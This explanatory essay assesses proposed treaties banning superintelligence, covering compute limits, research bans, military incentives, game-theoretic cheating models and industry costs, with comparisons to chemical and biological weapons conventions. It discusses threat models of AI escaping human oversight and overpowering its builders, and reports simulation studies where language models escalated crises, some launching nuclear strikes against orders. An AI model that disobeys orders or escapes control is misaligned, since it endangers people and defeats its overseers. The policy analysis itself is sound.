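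The bill's flexibility makes it hard to predict what it would forbid. A model that is better at writing software is usually better at finding flaws in it, so a company could improve a model's hacking skill while making an ordinary programming assistant. The bill also forbids automated AI research, which it defines as research substantially carried out by AI with "material autonomy". A system has this autonomy if it influences the aims or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. Companies, which already use AI to write much of their code, might stay within the law by having somebody approve each stage, even if that person merely signed off what the AI proposed.

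Even campaigners who agree on the aim have not settled on one definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also supports, describes superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. An AI that could take over a government would meet any of these definitions. But they are meant to draw a line well before that point, and they differ on which less capable systems they cover.

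### Limits on training compute

Training compute is easier to define than intelligence. MIRI's draft uses it to sort all new training into three bands:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval, and the treaty authorities monitor the training.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.

The upper limit is well below the training compute of frontier models. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so a developer could not legally reproduce either of these 2025 models. They admit that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, but they prefer a low limit because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Developers could still build specialised systems, such as those that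 drive cars.

A limit on training would have little effect if anyone could run thousands of chips in private. The draft therefore forbids keeping more than 16 H100s, or other chips with the same total speed, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Chips count together if they are in the same place, work on the same job or have connections faster than 25 gigabits a second, which is more than a home internet line can carry. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would exceed the limit in one unmonitored building.

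The chip limit protects the upper threshold much better than the lower one. The annotated treaty rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, a reasonable allowance for real training, 16 of them would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations but only about two weeks to perform 10²². A small company could therefore cross the lower threshold on hardware that nobody monitors, and the authorities would have to rely on the company to ask for approval.

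Miotti's 2023 draft has the same upper limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, but forbids people to possess or use a system above it as well as to develop one. OpenAI had by then trained GPT-4 with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so OpenAI's customers would have had to give up the model. MIRI's draft is easier to accept because it takes nothing away from people who already use AI. But it also leaves the strongest existing models in use, and developers may find ways to get more out of them without further training.

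Miotti would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence regardless of the compute used. This covers systems built with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, but it brings back all the difficulties of defining a forbidden result. He calls the compute thresholds "imperfect proxies" and proposes that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise them.

### How a compute threshold goes out of date

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute that a given ability requires. If an ability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will take C/rᵗ operations after t years. A requirement of 10²⁴ operations falls to 10²² when rᵗ = 100, which is after t = ln 100 / ln r years.

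The table applies this formula to several rates. The last column shows how long 16 H100s, running at half speed, would take to train a model of the same ability if they started three years from now. If they started today, they would take about four years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until a 10²⁴ capability needs only 10²² | Training time on 16 H100s, three years from now |
|---|---|---|
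| 1.5-fold | 11.4 | 14 months |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8 weeks |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1 week |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 9 hours |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 10 minutes |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a study by Ho and colleagues (2024) of models from 2012 to 2023. That study counted only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of general data. More recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, places models on a common scale of ability and compares this with the compute used to train them. It concludes that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same ability.

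The highest estimate is also the most doubtful. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and finds a fall of between 16-fold and 60-fold a year. A commenter on its LessWrong copy objected that the result depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used an unusual amount of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. The commenter expected a result close to the older estimates if those two models were left out.

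Even at the threefold rate, a ban with a fixed limit would slow AI down but not stop it. After 4.2 years, a developer who obeyed the 10²⁴ limit could train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

Thresholds in ordinary law have the same weakness. A US Senate bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by CongressDocket, although Congress could approve a different definition later. At the threefold rate, a developer could match a model just over that line a year later with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the definition would not cover the new model. The lower limit in MIRI's draft leaves more room for error, but a regulator who knows only a model's compute can still misjudge its capability.

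The parties to a treaty could keep lowering the limits. In the annotated treaty, the head of a new international agency could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless an executive council approved it by majority vote. This is much faster than Miotti's yearly conference or the CWC, whose members took more than a year after the Salisbury attack just to agree to add Novichok agents to a list.

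Even if a procedure allowed the limits to be lowered quickly, each reduction would affect more people. If the chip limit had to fall threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. If it had to fall sixfold each year, this would take about a year and a half. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. They doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

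### Banning research

MIRI's draft restricts research to keep the compute limits effective. It forbids research that leads towards superintelligence and research that would make the treaty harder to verify. Developers permitted to train medium-sized models might have to choose from a list of approved methods, so that an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, alone cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. Governments would have time to lower the limits if the decline were steady, but a single discovery like this might leave them with little warning. Somebody might also find a way to build AI with far fewer chips, which would make the compute limits ineffective.

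Research limits would probably slow the decline without stopping it. If the computation needed for a given capability fell 1.5-fold each year, it would take more than eleven years to drop from 10²⁴ operations to 10²², long enough for a treaty to build up its institutions. But MIRI thinks the ban might have to last for decades. After thirty years at the same rate, the capability would need only about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which a single H100 can perform in an hour and a half. No one knows whether the trend could continue that long. If it did, a ban that lasted for decades would need to halt nearly all progress in the field rather than just slow it.

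A short pause could do without research limits if negotiators set the first compute limit low enough to allow for the expected decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that amount falls threefold each year, keeping capabilities that now take 10²⁴ FLOP out of reach for three years would require a starting limit 27 times lower, at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. This would be simpler to agree on than a list of forbidden research subjects, but it would rule out more harmless training from the first day.

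Critics can fairly object that research limits on this scale have no precedent. The CWC and the BWC restrict research by forbidding states to develop weapons, but scientists may still study nerve agents or anthrax to protect people from them. Scher and colleagues cite US restrictions on publishing nuclear research as support, but those restrictions kept knowledge from other countries while American weapons laboratories continued to work. An AI ban would have to stop the leading laboratories themselves, whose research is mostly commercial.

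The annotated treaty also shows how hard it is to keep such a ban narrow. Its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes model design, data selection and training algorithms, which make up most of what an AI researcher does. It leaves out methods that don't change the model itself, such as writing better prompts, although these can also make AI more capable. According to the annotations, the definition of AI may be too broad and could cover spellcheckers, but a narrower one that covered only machine learning might encourage developers to invent something it doesn't cover.

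Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the ban last. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, few enough for governments to keep track of. Tracking them would help against large companies, which need teams of specialists, but less against an outsider with a good idea, who needs no factory or rare material to develop it.

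In 2024 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and then chief AI scientist at Meta, compared calls for urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. The comparison also applies to a treaty, because its drafters would be writing rules for a machine whose design nobody knows.

LeCun's argument is strong against a treaty that only forbids superintelligence, because nobody can say exactly what the word covers. It is weaker against limits on chips and training, which apply to equipment that exists. Engineers also made airliners safer by studying crashes, whereas advocates of an AI ban think the first serious AI failure might leave no chance to learn from it. Progress has also weakened the suggestion that the question is remote. OpenAI's president now describes his company's latest model as possible AGI, whereas no aircraft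 company in 1925 was describing its latest model as a possible jet airliner.

However, LeCun may be right that superhuman AI will need a different design from today's systems. Limits based on present methods would then cover the wrong technology, and the new one might need so little computing that nobody would notice its development. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would not withstand such a breakthrough. The drafters of the CWC could ban poisons that no one had invented, because every chemical weapon has to be toxic. Nobody has found a similar property that every superintelligence must have and that inspectors could measure before the system was finished.

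## Military usefulness and the incentive to cheat

States will break even a clear limit if they expect to gain more by secretly crossing it than by keeping to it. The expected gain depends partly on how much the banned technology would add to their military power. On one common view, the great powers accepted the CWC and the BWC because chemical and biological weapons added almost nothing to their military power. Frontier AI already adds some, and many governments expect it to add much more.

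### Why strong armies gave up gas and germs

The historian Bret Devereaux argues in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* that strong armies stopped using gas because it didn't work well enough for them, and that morality had little to do with it. He draws on the political scientist Stephen Biddle's account of the "modern system", a way of fighting that armies developed during the two world wars to survive industrial firepower. Soldiers spread out, hide and keep moving, and attackers try to get round the enemy's strong points faster than the defenders can react. Fighting this way requires vehicles, radios, long training and capable junior officers. Armies without them dig in, which Devereaux calls the static system. In 1991 Iraq had modern tanks but fought statically, and it lost more than 25,000 soldiers while the American-led coalition lost 292.

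Gas is poorly suited to the modern system. Mustard gas stays on the ground and gets in the way of the attacker's own advance. Sarin disperses quickly, but it is expensive and doesn't keep well. Protection is also cheap. A good mask costs about 270 dollars and a protective suit about 200, which together is less than the soldier's rifle. Nothing a soldier can wear will stop a one-ton bomb. In 1995, members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway, where conditions were better for gas than an army could count on. They killed 12 people and injured about a thousand. A ton of high explosive usually does more for less money, and Devereaux thinks that whether an army wants a weapon depends on how it compares with the alternative.

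His best evidence is how the same governments treat other weapons. The United States and Russia refuse to join the treaty against land mines, but both have destroyed the chemical weapons they declared. He infers that they expect to need mines again but not gas. The political scientist Richard Price would point instead to a taboo on gas in particular, which would also explain the pattern.

The Second World War is harder to interpret. Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation explains why the armies in Europe did not gas each other, because he can't imagine Stalin holding back a winning weapon when German troops were near Moscow. But a government has little reason to start using a weapon that offers only a small advantage if the enemy will retaliate with it, so gas's low value and the fear of retaliation may together have discouraged its use. The main powers also kept large stocks of gas ready,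 which suggests they did not think it worthless.

Biological weapons appealed even less to a strong state. In 1969, three years before the BWC, President Richard Nixon renounced them altogether, while promising only not to use chemical weapons first. Cross (2017), in *Long Ignored*, lists the arguments that accompanied the decision: biological weapons were inhumane, uncontrollable, ineffective, or obsolete beside modern conventional weapons. All but the first are practical objections. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, also stresses the practical side, writing that germs are easy to make but hard to use, and may infect the attacker. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a large attack, so it gave up little, and it stood to gain if poorer countries, which could afford germs but not nuclear weapons, followed its example.

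The Soviet leadership judged differently. It had a nuclear arsenal comparable to America's and joined the BWC, but kept a secret biological weapons programme that lasted until Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, ended it in 1992. The low military value of biological weapons made the treaty easy for the Americans to accept, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from cheating.

### Governments that still found them useful

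Cross, a former CIA analyst, argues that chemical and biological weapons work well against people who cannot protect themselves. His examples include attacks by Spain in the Rif war of the 1920s, Italy in 1935 and 1936, Egypt in the 1960s and Iraq in 1988.

Cross knows most about Rhodesia, a white-minority state that fought black nationalist guerrillas in the 1970s. The guerrillas avoided the army and attacked civilians, so soldiers had trouble finding them. A small team of relative novices with basic equipment set out to poison them in their camps and villages. If the Rhodesian sources are right, the poison at times caused more guerrilla casualties than conventional operations did. Western diplomats, spies and reporters did not notice the poisoning. Cross found no sign that the Rhodesian authorities had discussed how other countries might react.

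Syria acquired chemical weapons in the 1980s to deter Israel, whose 1982 invasion of Lebanon had exposed Syria's weakness, but later used them against its own people. In April 2017 government forces attacked the town of Khan Sheikhoun with chemical weapons. US intelligence agencies concluded that the attack was a response to a rebel offensive that threatened key infrastructure, and a senior American official added that the government was short of soldiers. Devereaux's comparison with the alternative explains this case well. Bashar al-Assad's forces had few modern bombs and would otherwise have dropped barrels packed with explosives, nails and scrap metal. The people they attacked also had no gas masks.

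Cross and Devereaux disagree more about the rules against these weapons than about the weapons themselves. Cross thinks the rules stop restraining any regime that is fighting for survival. Chris Quillen, a researcher whom Cross cites, concludes the opposite from some of the same cases, arguing that the rules must have had some influence on Arab governments because they turned to gas only as a last resort.

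The evidence suggests that powerful states lost little by giving up chemical and biological weapons because they had better ones. The weapons were still useful to some weaker governments, which went on using them against people without protection. This pattern helped the Chemical Weapons Convention, because the countries best able to build a large secret arsenal mostly had the least reason to want one. An AI ban would lack that advantage, because the United States and China are the best able to build more advanced AI and also have the most to gain from it. Neither has a better technology to use instead.

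### What AI adds to military power

Hacking is the clearest example of what frontier models can now do for a state. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release because of its skill at cyberattacks. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) quotes General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, as saying that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Rival governments are unlikely to protect their secrets much better. Such a model also helps its owner find and repair weaknesses before an enemy exploits them. A government that gave up better models would therefore lose the chance to break into other countries' networks and would fear for its own. The Trump administration soon treated the technology as a strategic asset. By late June it had barred foreigners from using Mythos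 and a scaled-back public version, Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both.

Armed forces also want AI to help commanders decide faster. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an American programme that collects information from every branch of the armed forces and uses AI to interpret it. The plan extends to nuclear command and communications, and arms manufacturers have partnered with leading AI companies to supply such tools.

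The benefits here are less certain than in hacking. In 2025 US government auditors were still urging the Defense Department to find a way to measure the programme's progress. In one study, five language models, including GPT-4, were put in charge of countries in simulated crises. All of them tended to escalate, and most occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A later study of twelve newer models again found catastrophic behaviour, including nuclear strikes launched against orders. All these models are now out of date, but a military gains from faster advice only if the advice is sound.

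In Ukraine, AI is changing a weapon that both sides use in large numbers. Dasdan cites reports that Ukraine made about 2.2 million drones in 2024 and was forecast to make more than 4.5 million in 2025. Drones now cause more casualties than any other weapon in the war. Human pilots steer most of them by radio, and by one account about nine in ten strikes with exploding drones fail because the enemy jams the signal or the target is out of range. This gives both sides a strong reason to let drones guide themselves. By late 2025, some Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target, then pursue and hit it without further help. In March 2026, Ukraine gave its partners access to battlefield data for training AI, and its defence minister said that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems". Official policy still leaves the final decision to a person.

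Armies' use of AI in drones is strong evidence that they want the technology, but it does little to show that a ban on advanced AI is infeasible. Drone guidance software has to run on a small computer in a cheap, single-use aircraft, so it doesn't require anything close to a frontier model. MIRI's draft treaty would still allow such specialised systems.

AI also does not improve every weapon enough to make it militarily useful. In August 2026, American researchers used AI to design new viruses that attack bacteria. Lewis accepts that such tools could help somebody design a more sophisticated biological weapon, but the attacker would still risk infecting their own side.

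Under most of the proposed bans, armed forces could also keep the AI they have but would give up the next models. Nobody knows how much better those would be at hacking, planning or analysing intelligence. For a government that has just seen one model enter nearly all its classified networks, this uncertainty is a reason to keep developing AI, because a rival's next model might succeed against it.

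### The danger to the owner

Advocates of an AI ban reply that superintelligence would have no military use, because no state could control it. Miotti sees no technical way to keep people in control of a superintelligence, and concludes that no country has an interest in building one or in anyone else building one.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from their opponents' premises. People who want the United States to win the race assume that superintelligence would overpower any army and even undermine nuclear deterrence. If that is right, a superintelligence that escaped control would overpower the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive lead would require a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could otherwise keep pace, and that such a jump would leave engineers little time to learn how to control the system.

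If a country succeeded in building advanced AI, whoever commanded the system would be stronger than the rest of the government. Katzke and Futerman see this as a threat to American democracy, but a dictator who expected to be in command might see it as a benefit.

The reply is convincing if control would probably fail, but it will change a government's behaviour only if its leaders believe that control would probably fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point and argues that fear of losing control is rising. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that raised concerns about catastrophic risks. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a separate statement that year calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated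 as a global priority. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further and called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

But signing a declaration is much easier for a government than halting its most promising technology. Miotti himself complains that most policymakers still do not take the danger seriously, and Lewis writes that China seems to believe it can manage the risks without a pause. Lewis considers a shared sense of danger the first condition for any agreement. American and Soviet leaders shared that sense because they remembered the Second World War and had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. No AI accident has yet frightened governments in that way.

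Miotti's argument also applies better to superintelligence than to the systems just below it. A model that breaks into networks on command is a useful weapon, even if its successors might not be. Yet an AI ban would have to stop development somewhere near that level, because nobody knows exactly where control would fail.

Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are nearly impossible to tell apart. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence, because they expect projects to build it to look different from most civilian AI development. The difference would be smaller if developers reached superintelligence by gradually improving ordinary models. The last controllable model might then look much like the first uncontrollable one, and might also be its owner's most valuable weapon yet.

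### When cheating pays

A simple model helps to compare these temptations. Suppose that two rival states have agreed to halt, and that one of them is thinking of building the forbidden system in secret. Count the result of a mutual halt as zero, and let:

- A be the value to the state of building the system alone and keeping control of it
- q be the chance that building it ends in catastrophe
- L be the loss from a catastrophe
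- d be the chance that other states catch the cheat
- S be the penalty they then impose, which could be anything from lost trade to a military strike

Cheating pays when (1 − q)A − qL is greater than dS, the expected penalty.

The table shows the expected penalty needed to deter a state, with L = 100 throughout. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure the value of a superintelligence or the harm from losing control of one.

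| What the state would build | A | q | Expected penalty needed | Penalty needed if other states catch half of all cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A weapon of little use, such as gas for a strong army | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Superintelligence, if leaders see no risk | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Superintelligence, at a 2% risk | 10 | 2% | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| Superintelligence, at a 5% risk | 10 | 5% | 4.5 | 9 |
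| Superintelligence, at an 8% risk | 10 | 8% | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Superintelligence, at a 10% risk | 10 | 10% | None | None |
| A controllable system just below superintelligence | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

If leaders put the risk at 2%, deterring a state from building superintelligence takes an expected penalty about sixteen times as large as the one needed for gas. The temptation to build falls quickly as their estimate of the risk, q, rises, and it disappears when q reaches A/(A + L), or about 9%. Above that, a state that trusts its rival to halt has no reason to build, even if nobody would punish it.

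This break-even point depends only on the ratio of L to A. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same reasoning. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. If it is 99 times as bad, 1% is enough. Hunter Ash, a commentator whom the post quotes, claimed that a deal would require a risk "well north of 50%". This is true only if leaders think a catastrophe would be no worse than winning would be good.

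The last row of the table shows the weakness in Miotti's argument. If leaders put the risk from superintelligence at 8%, an expected penalty of 1.2 would keep them from building it, but it would take a penalty of 3 to deter them from building the less capable system, which they would not fear. Successful safety research could also make a halt harder to keep. If it persuaded leaders that the risk had fallen from 8% to 2%, the expected penalty needed to deter them would rise from 1.2 to 7.8, though fewer people might want a ban by then.

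The relevant value of q is the leaders' estimate for their own project. Amodei and Musk both run companies that build frontier AI, and both have put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. They may think their own companies would be more careful than others, or that somebody else would go ahead anyway. Governments could reason the same way.

### Prisoner's dilemmas and trust dilemmas

Whether a state builds also depends on what it expects its rival to do. The LessWrong post assumes that losing to a rival's superintelligence is as bad for a state as winning is good, and that each side has an even chance of finishing first if both build. The risk of catastrophe depends only on whichever system is finished first. With A = 10 and L = 100 as before, one state's expected results are:

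| What the two states do | At a 2% risk | At a 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0 | 0 |
| The state builds alone | 7.8 | −6.5 |
| Both build | −2 | −15 |
| Only the rival builds | −11.8 | −23.5 |

At a 2% risk, a race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by building whatever its rival does, and a promise to halt will not last without penalties. At 15%, a mutual halt is the best result for both, so a state that expects its rival to halt will halt too. Katzke and Futerman call this second case a trust dilemma and argue that it better describes the race.

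Trust dilemmas can still end in races. At a 15% risk, a state that expects its rival to build does better by building too (−15) than by holding back (−23.5). The rival's system would endanger it either way, and holding back would also remove any chance of winning. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence they are about to build, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as an uncontrolled one, they will go ahead despite the risk to human survival.

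Katzke and Futerman infer that inspections need not be perfect, because they only have to reassure each side that the other is probably complying. The model partly supports this. At a 15% risk, a state will keep to the halt if it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is below about 43%. At a 10% risk, that threshold falls to 10%. Inspections can therefore be fairly crude if leaders are very frightened, but have to be much better if leaders are only moderately worried.

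A race might make a catastrophe more likely by encouraging haste. If the risk rose from 15% to 25% when both states built advanced AI, a state would do slightly better to stay out (a payoff of −23.5) than to join in (−25).

Some governments may not want a mutual halt. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two reckless players earn 2 points each per round and two careful ones earn 1. Over the whole race, careful players can each expect 59 points, while reckless players can each expect 68 multiplied by the chance that they do not lose everything. Caution is therefore better for both only if the risk of losing everything is above about 13%. A government that thinks AI is mostly safe and profitable is like a player facing a lower risk than that, and has no reason to negotiate.

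In more detailed models, too, the incentive to race depends on how the added risk compares with the benefit of coming first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Suppose coming first is worth F, coming second is worth G, and a careful country has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating one. If either country accelerates, both lose c from the added risk. A country gains by accelerating against a careful rival when (0.5 − x)(F − G) is greater than c. With F = 10, G = 2 and x = 0.2, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2.4. If c is above 2.4, they can settle into either both being careful or both accelerating.

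Roussel and colleagues also consider what happens when one state is ahead. They assume that a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything and the contest is fairly predictable, their formulas imply the following for two evenly matched states:

- If they consider a catastrophe less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
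- Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does.

The incentives change when one state is ahead. If one state has an 88% chance of winning when both are equally careful, the state behind will not join a pause unless it considers a catastrophe about 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The leader needs much less persuading, because it expects to win without taking the risk. If China believes it is well behind, it may therefore be harder to persuade than the United States, even if both governments fear a catastrophe equally.

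In both Abraham's and Roussel's models, somebody eventually builds the system even if both states are careful. The models therefore describe a slower race better than an indefinite ban, under which neither state would ever get the prize. They would also fit a temporary halt better than an indefinite ban, because each side could still hope to win later.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. The risk of disaster grows as AI gets further ahead of safety. If the risk is low, the firms race, and if it is high, the leader slows down to let safety catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can persist. If profits would grow by 5% a year in a race but by only 2% at the pace of safety research, both firms would be better off at the slower pace if racing carried a risk equivalent to more than about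 3% a year. The result is about companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

Secrecy makes this restraint harder to sustain. If firms can hide new abilities until they release a product, one of them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so abandoning restraint becomes more attractive. States would have the same problem with a model like Mythos, which its developer had before the public knew what it could do.

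Repeated dealings can help deter cheating, because a state that holds back today can threaten to race later if its rival cheats. Abraham and colleagues find that this works best while the decisive system still seems far away, because less time remains to punish cheating as it gets closer. In their model, the threat also works only if careful development brings in more along the way than an all-out race would. Under an AI ban, that would depend largely on how much companies could still earn from the AI they were allowed to build. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that risks that accumulate over time could also create conditions for cooperation.

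## Commercial value and the economic cost of a ban

Governments want frontier AI for the income and growth they expect from it as well as for its military uses. The economic cost of a ban depends on separability, which can be measured roughly as the share of an industry's income that would survive the ban. This share was close to 100% for the chemical weapons ban, but for AI it depends on what the ban forbids.

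### What the CWC cost the chemical industry

The United States had about 20,000 chemical plants when it signed the CWC, and they made products worth $292.3 billion in 1991, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Weapons accounted for almost none of that value.

The industry had not always favoured a ban. During the First World War some American companies made gas, and afterwards they successfully lobbied the Senate against the Geneva Protocol, which the United States did not ratify until 1975. Protests during the Vietnam War against napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange persuaded chemical companies that military work could ruin their reputation. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American capacity, began to support a global ban. Its members no longer made chemical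 weapons and did not want to be seen defending them. They also wanted to help write the treaty, because they would have to live with the result if others wrote it badly.

This early start gave the companies considerable influence over the inspections. A plant may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate which areas inspectors enter. Routine inspections of a factory that makes large amounts of a common dual-use chemical require five days' notice, may last up to 24 hours, and can take place at most twice a year. In 1991 the industry asked for more inspections, with random checks across all capable plants worldwide. The plants that made the listed chemicals were mostly in Western countries, so wider checks would spread the burden to competitors. Negotiators accepted only part of this proposal. The US government worried about its military sites, and some developing countries wanted to protect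 their young chemical industries.

The burden turned out to be small. At an April 1997 hearing recorded in the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Commerce Department official estimated that about 2,000 American sites would have to file declarations. More than 90% of them would only fill in a three-page form, and inspectors would visit about 40 commercial sites a year. Kathleen Bailey, who worked at a government weapons laboratory and opposed the treaty, estimated that preparing a defence site for inspection would cost $200,000 to $500,000. If each of the 40 commercial inspections cost $500,000, the total would be $20 million a year, or about 0.005% of the industry's $365 billion in sales.

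Staying out of the CWC would have cost more than joining it. Members must restrict some chemical trade with non-members, and the industry estimated that this put $500 million to $600 million of American trade at risk each year, according to *Industry, business support CWC*, FAS's copy of a White House paper arguing for ratification.

Bailey's main objection was that inspections could enable spying. In trial inspections, testers had identified secret ingredients in rocket propellant from soil and water collected outside the buildings where it was made. Samples from outside an ordinary chemical plant revealed its product and some details of the process. The Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that inspections might add only marginally to industrial espionage, since spies had many other methods.

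Other critics thought the industry supported the treaty for the wrong reasons. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that the industry hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. The association's president told the Senate that such remarks outraged him. Still, the Office of Technology Assessment had listed looser export controls as a strong incentive for companies to back the treaty. An AI ban could win some commercial support in the same way if members could trade more freely in permitted chips and services.

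### The cost of destroying the stockpiles

Governments paid the largest bills. American officials once expected to destroy their chemical weapons within a few years for about $1.4 billion, but the work took decades and cost close to $42 billion, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2023). Axios' *U.S. destroys last of massive chemical weapons stockpile* (2023) cites an estimate of about $40 billion.

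Destroying just the last tenth of the U.S. chemical weapons stockpile cost a little over $13.5 billion, officials said in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Senior Officials Host Media Roundtable*. Residents near the depots in Colorado and Kentucky did not want incinerators, so Congress made the Army look for other methods. Officials expected to spend another $2 billion to $3 billion on cleaning and closing the plants.

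Russia had nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons to destroy, compared with America's 28,000, but spent far less. HeraldNet's *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons* gives the cost as more than 290 billion rubles, or over $5 billion, while an official quoted in Interfax's *Russia spends over 330 bln rubles to scrap chemical weapons* (2017) put it above 330 billion rubles. On the lower figure, Russia spent about $125,000 a tonne and the United States about $1.5 million. The United States also destroyed its weapons at about a third of Russia's speed. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*, says this was partly because more of the American stockpile contained explosive parts, which made the work harder and slower, while Russia kept its agents in large tanks without explosives.

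Most proposed AI bans would avoid this kind of expense, because superintelligence has not been built and there is nothing to dismantle. Their cost would be the income that companies and countries forgo, which is harder to measure and easier to dispute.

### Why the drug industry resisted inspections

Drug companies had no more interest in making weapons than chemical companies did. Their American trade association, PhRMA, supported the CWC and the aims of the BWC. But it fought routine inspections of its members' plants when governments tried to add an inspection system to the BWC in the 1990s.

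The companies had valuable secrets that were easy to carry away. Tucker (1998), in *Strengthening the BWC*, reports that the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin had been valued at more than $1 billion. PhRMA wanted inspections only after a specific accusation, and only if three-quarters of a governing council found probable cause. It also wanted the inspected company to make the final decision on what was secret, and it feared that a false accusation would damage a company's reputation.

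Tucker partly blames the White House, which largely left the drug companies out when it prepared its negotiating position. In 1978, American negotiators had invited the chemical industry to advise them, and the industry's support was later crucial in the Senate.

The drug industry and arms-control scientists disagreed less than it seemed about how to verify the bioweapons ban. In a joint paper, *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), representatives of the trade group PhRMA and arms-control scientists agreed on yearly declarations, on inspections after an accusation, and on letting site managers decide what inspectors could see, but disagreed about routine visits. The United States cited the risk to business secrets when it rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001, though its negotiator denied that drug-industry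 lobbying had decided the matter (USINFO, 2001). Over a dozen senior industry scientists and managers later helped plan trial inspections for CSIS, a Washington research institute.

AI developers have even more reason to worry about inspectors. A finished model is a file, so anyone who copies it has the whole product, whereas a rival who stole the insulin microbe would still have needed a factory and permission to sell the drug. The chemical industry's experience suggests that AI developers might accept inspections if they helped design them, but chemical companies were protecting secrets about how they made their products, and an AI inspector might get close to the product itself.

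### Present income and expected gains from AI

Anthropic's disclosures to investors show how much one leading developer has at stake. Its revenue was $16.8 billion between July and September 2026, and it made an adjusted profit, which leaves out some costs (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). By 31 October its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). At that rate, Anthropic would take in about as much in six months as the United States spent over more than thirty years destroying its chemical weapons.

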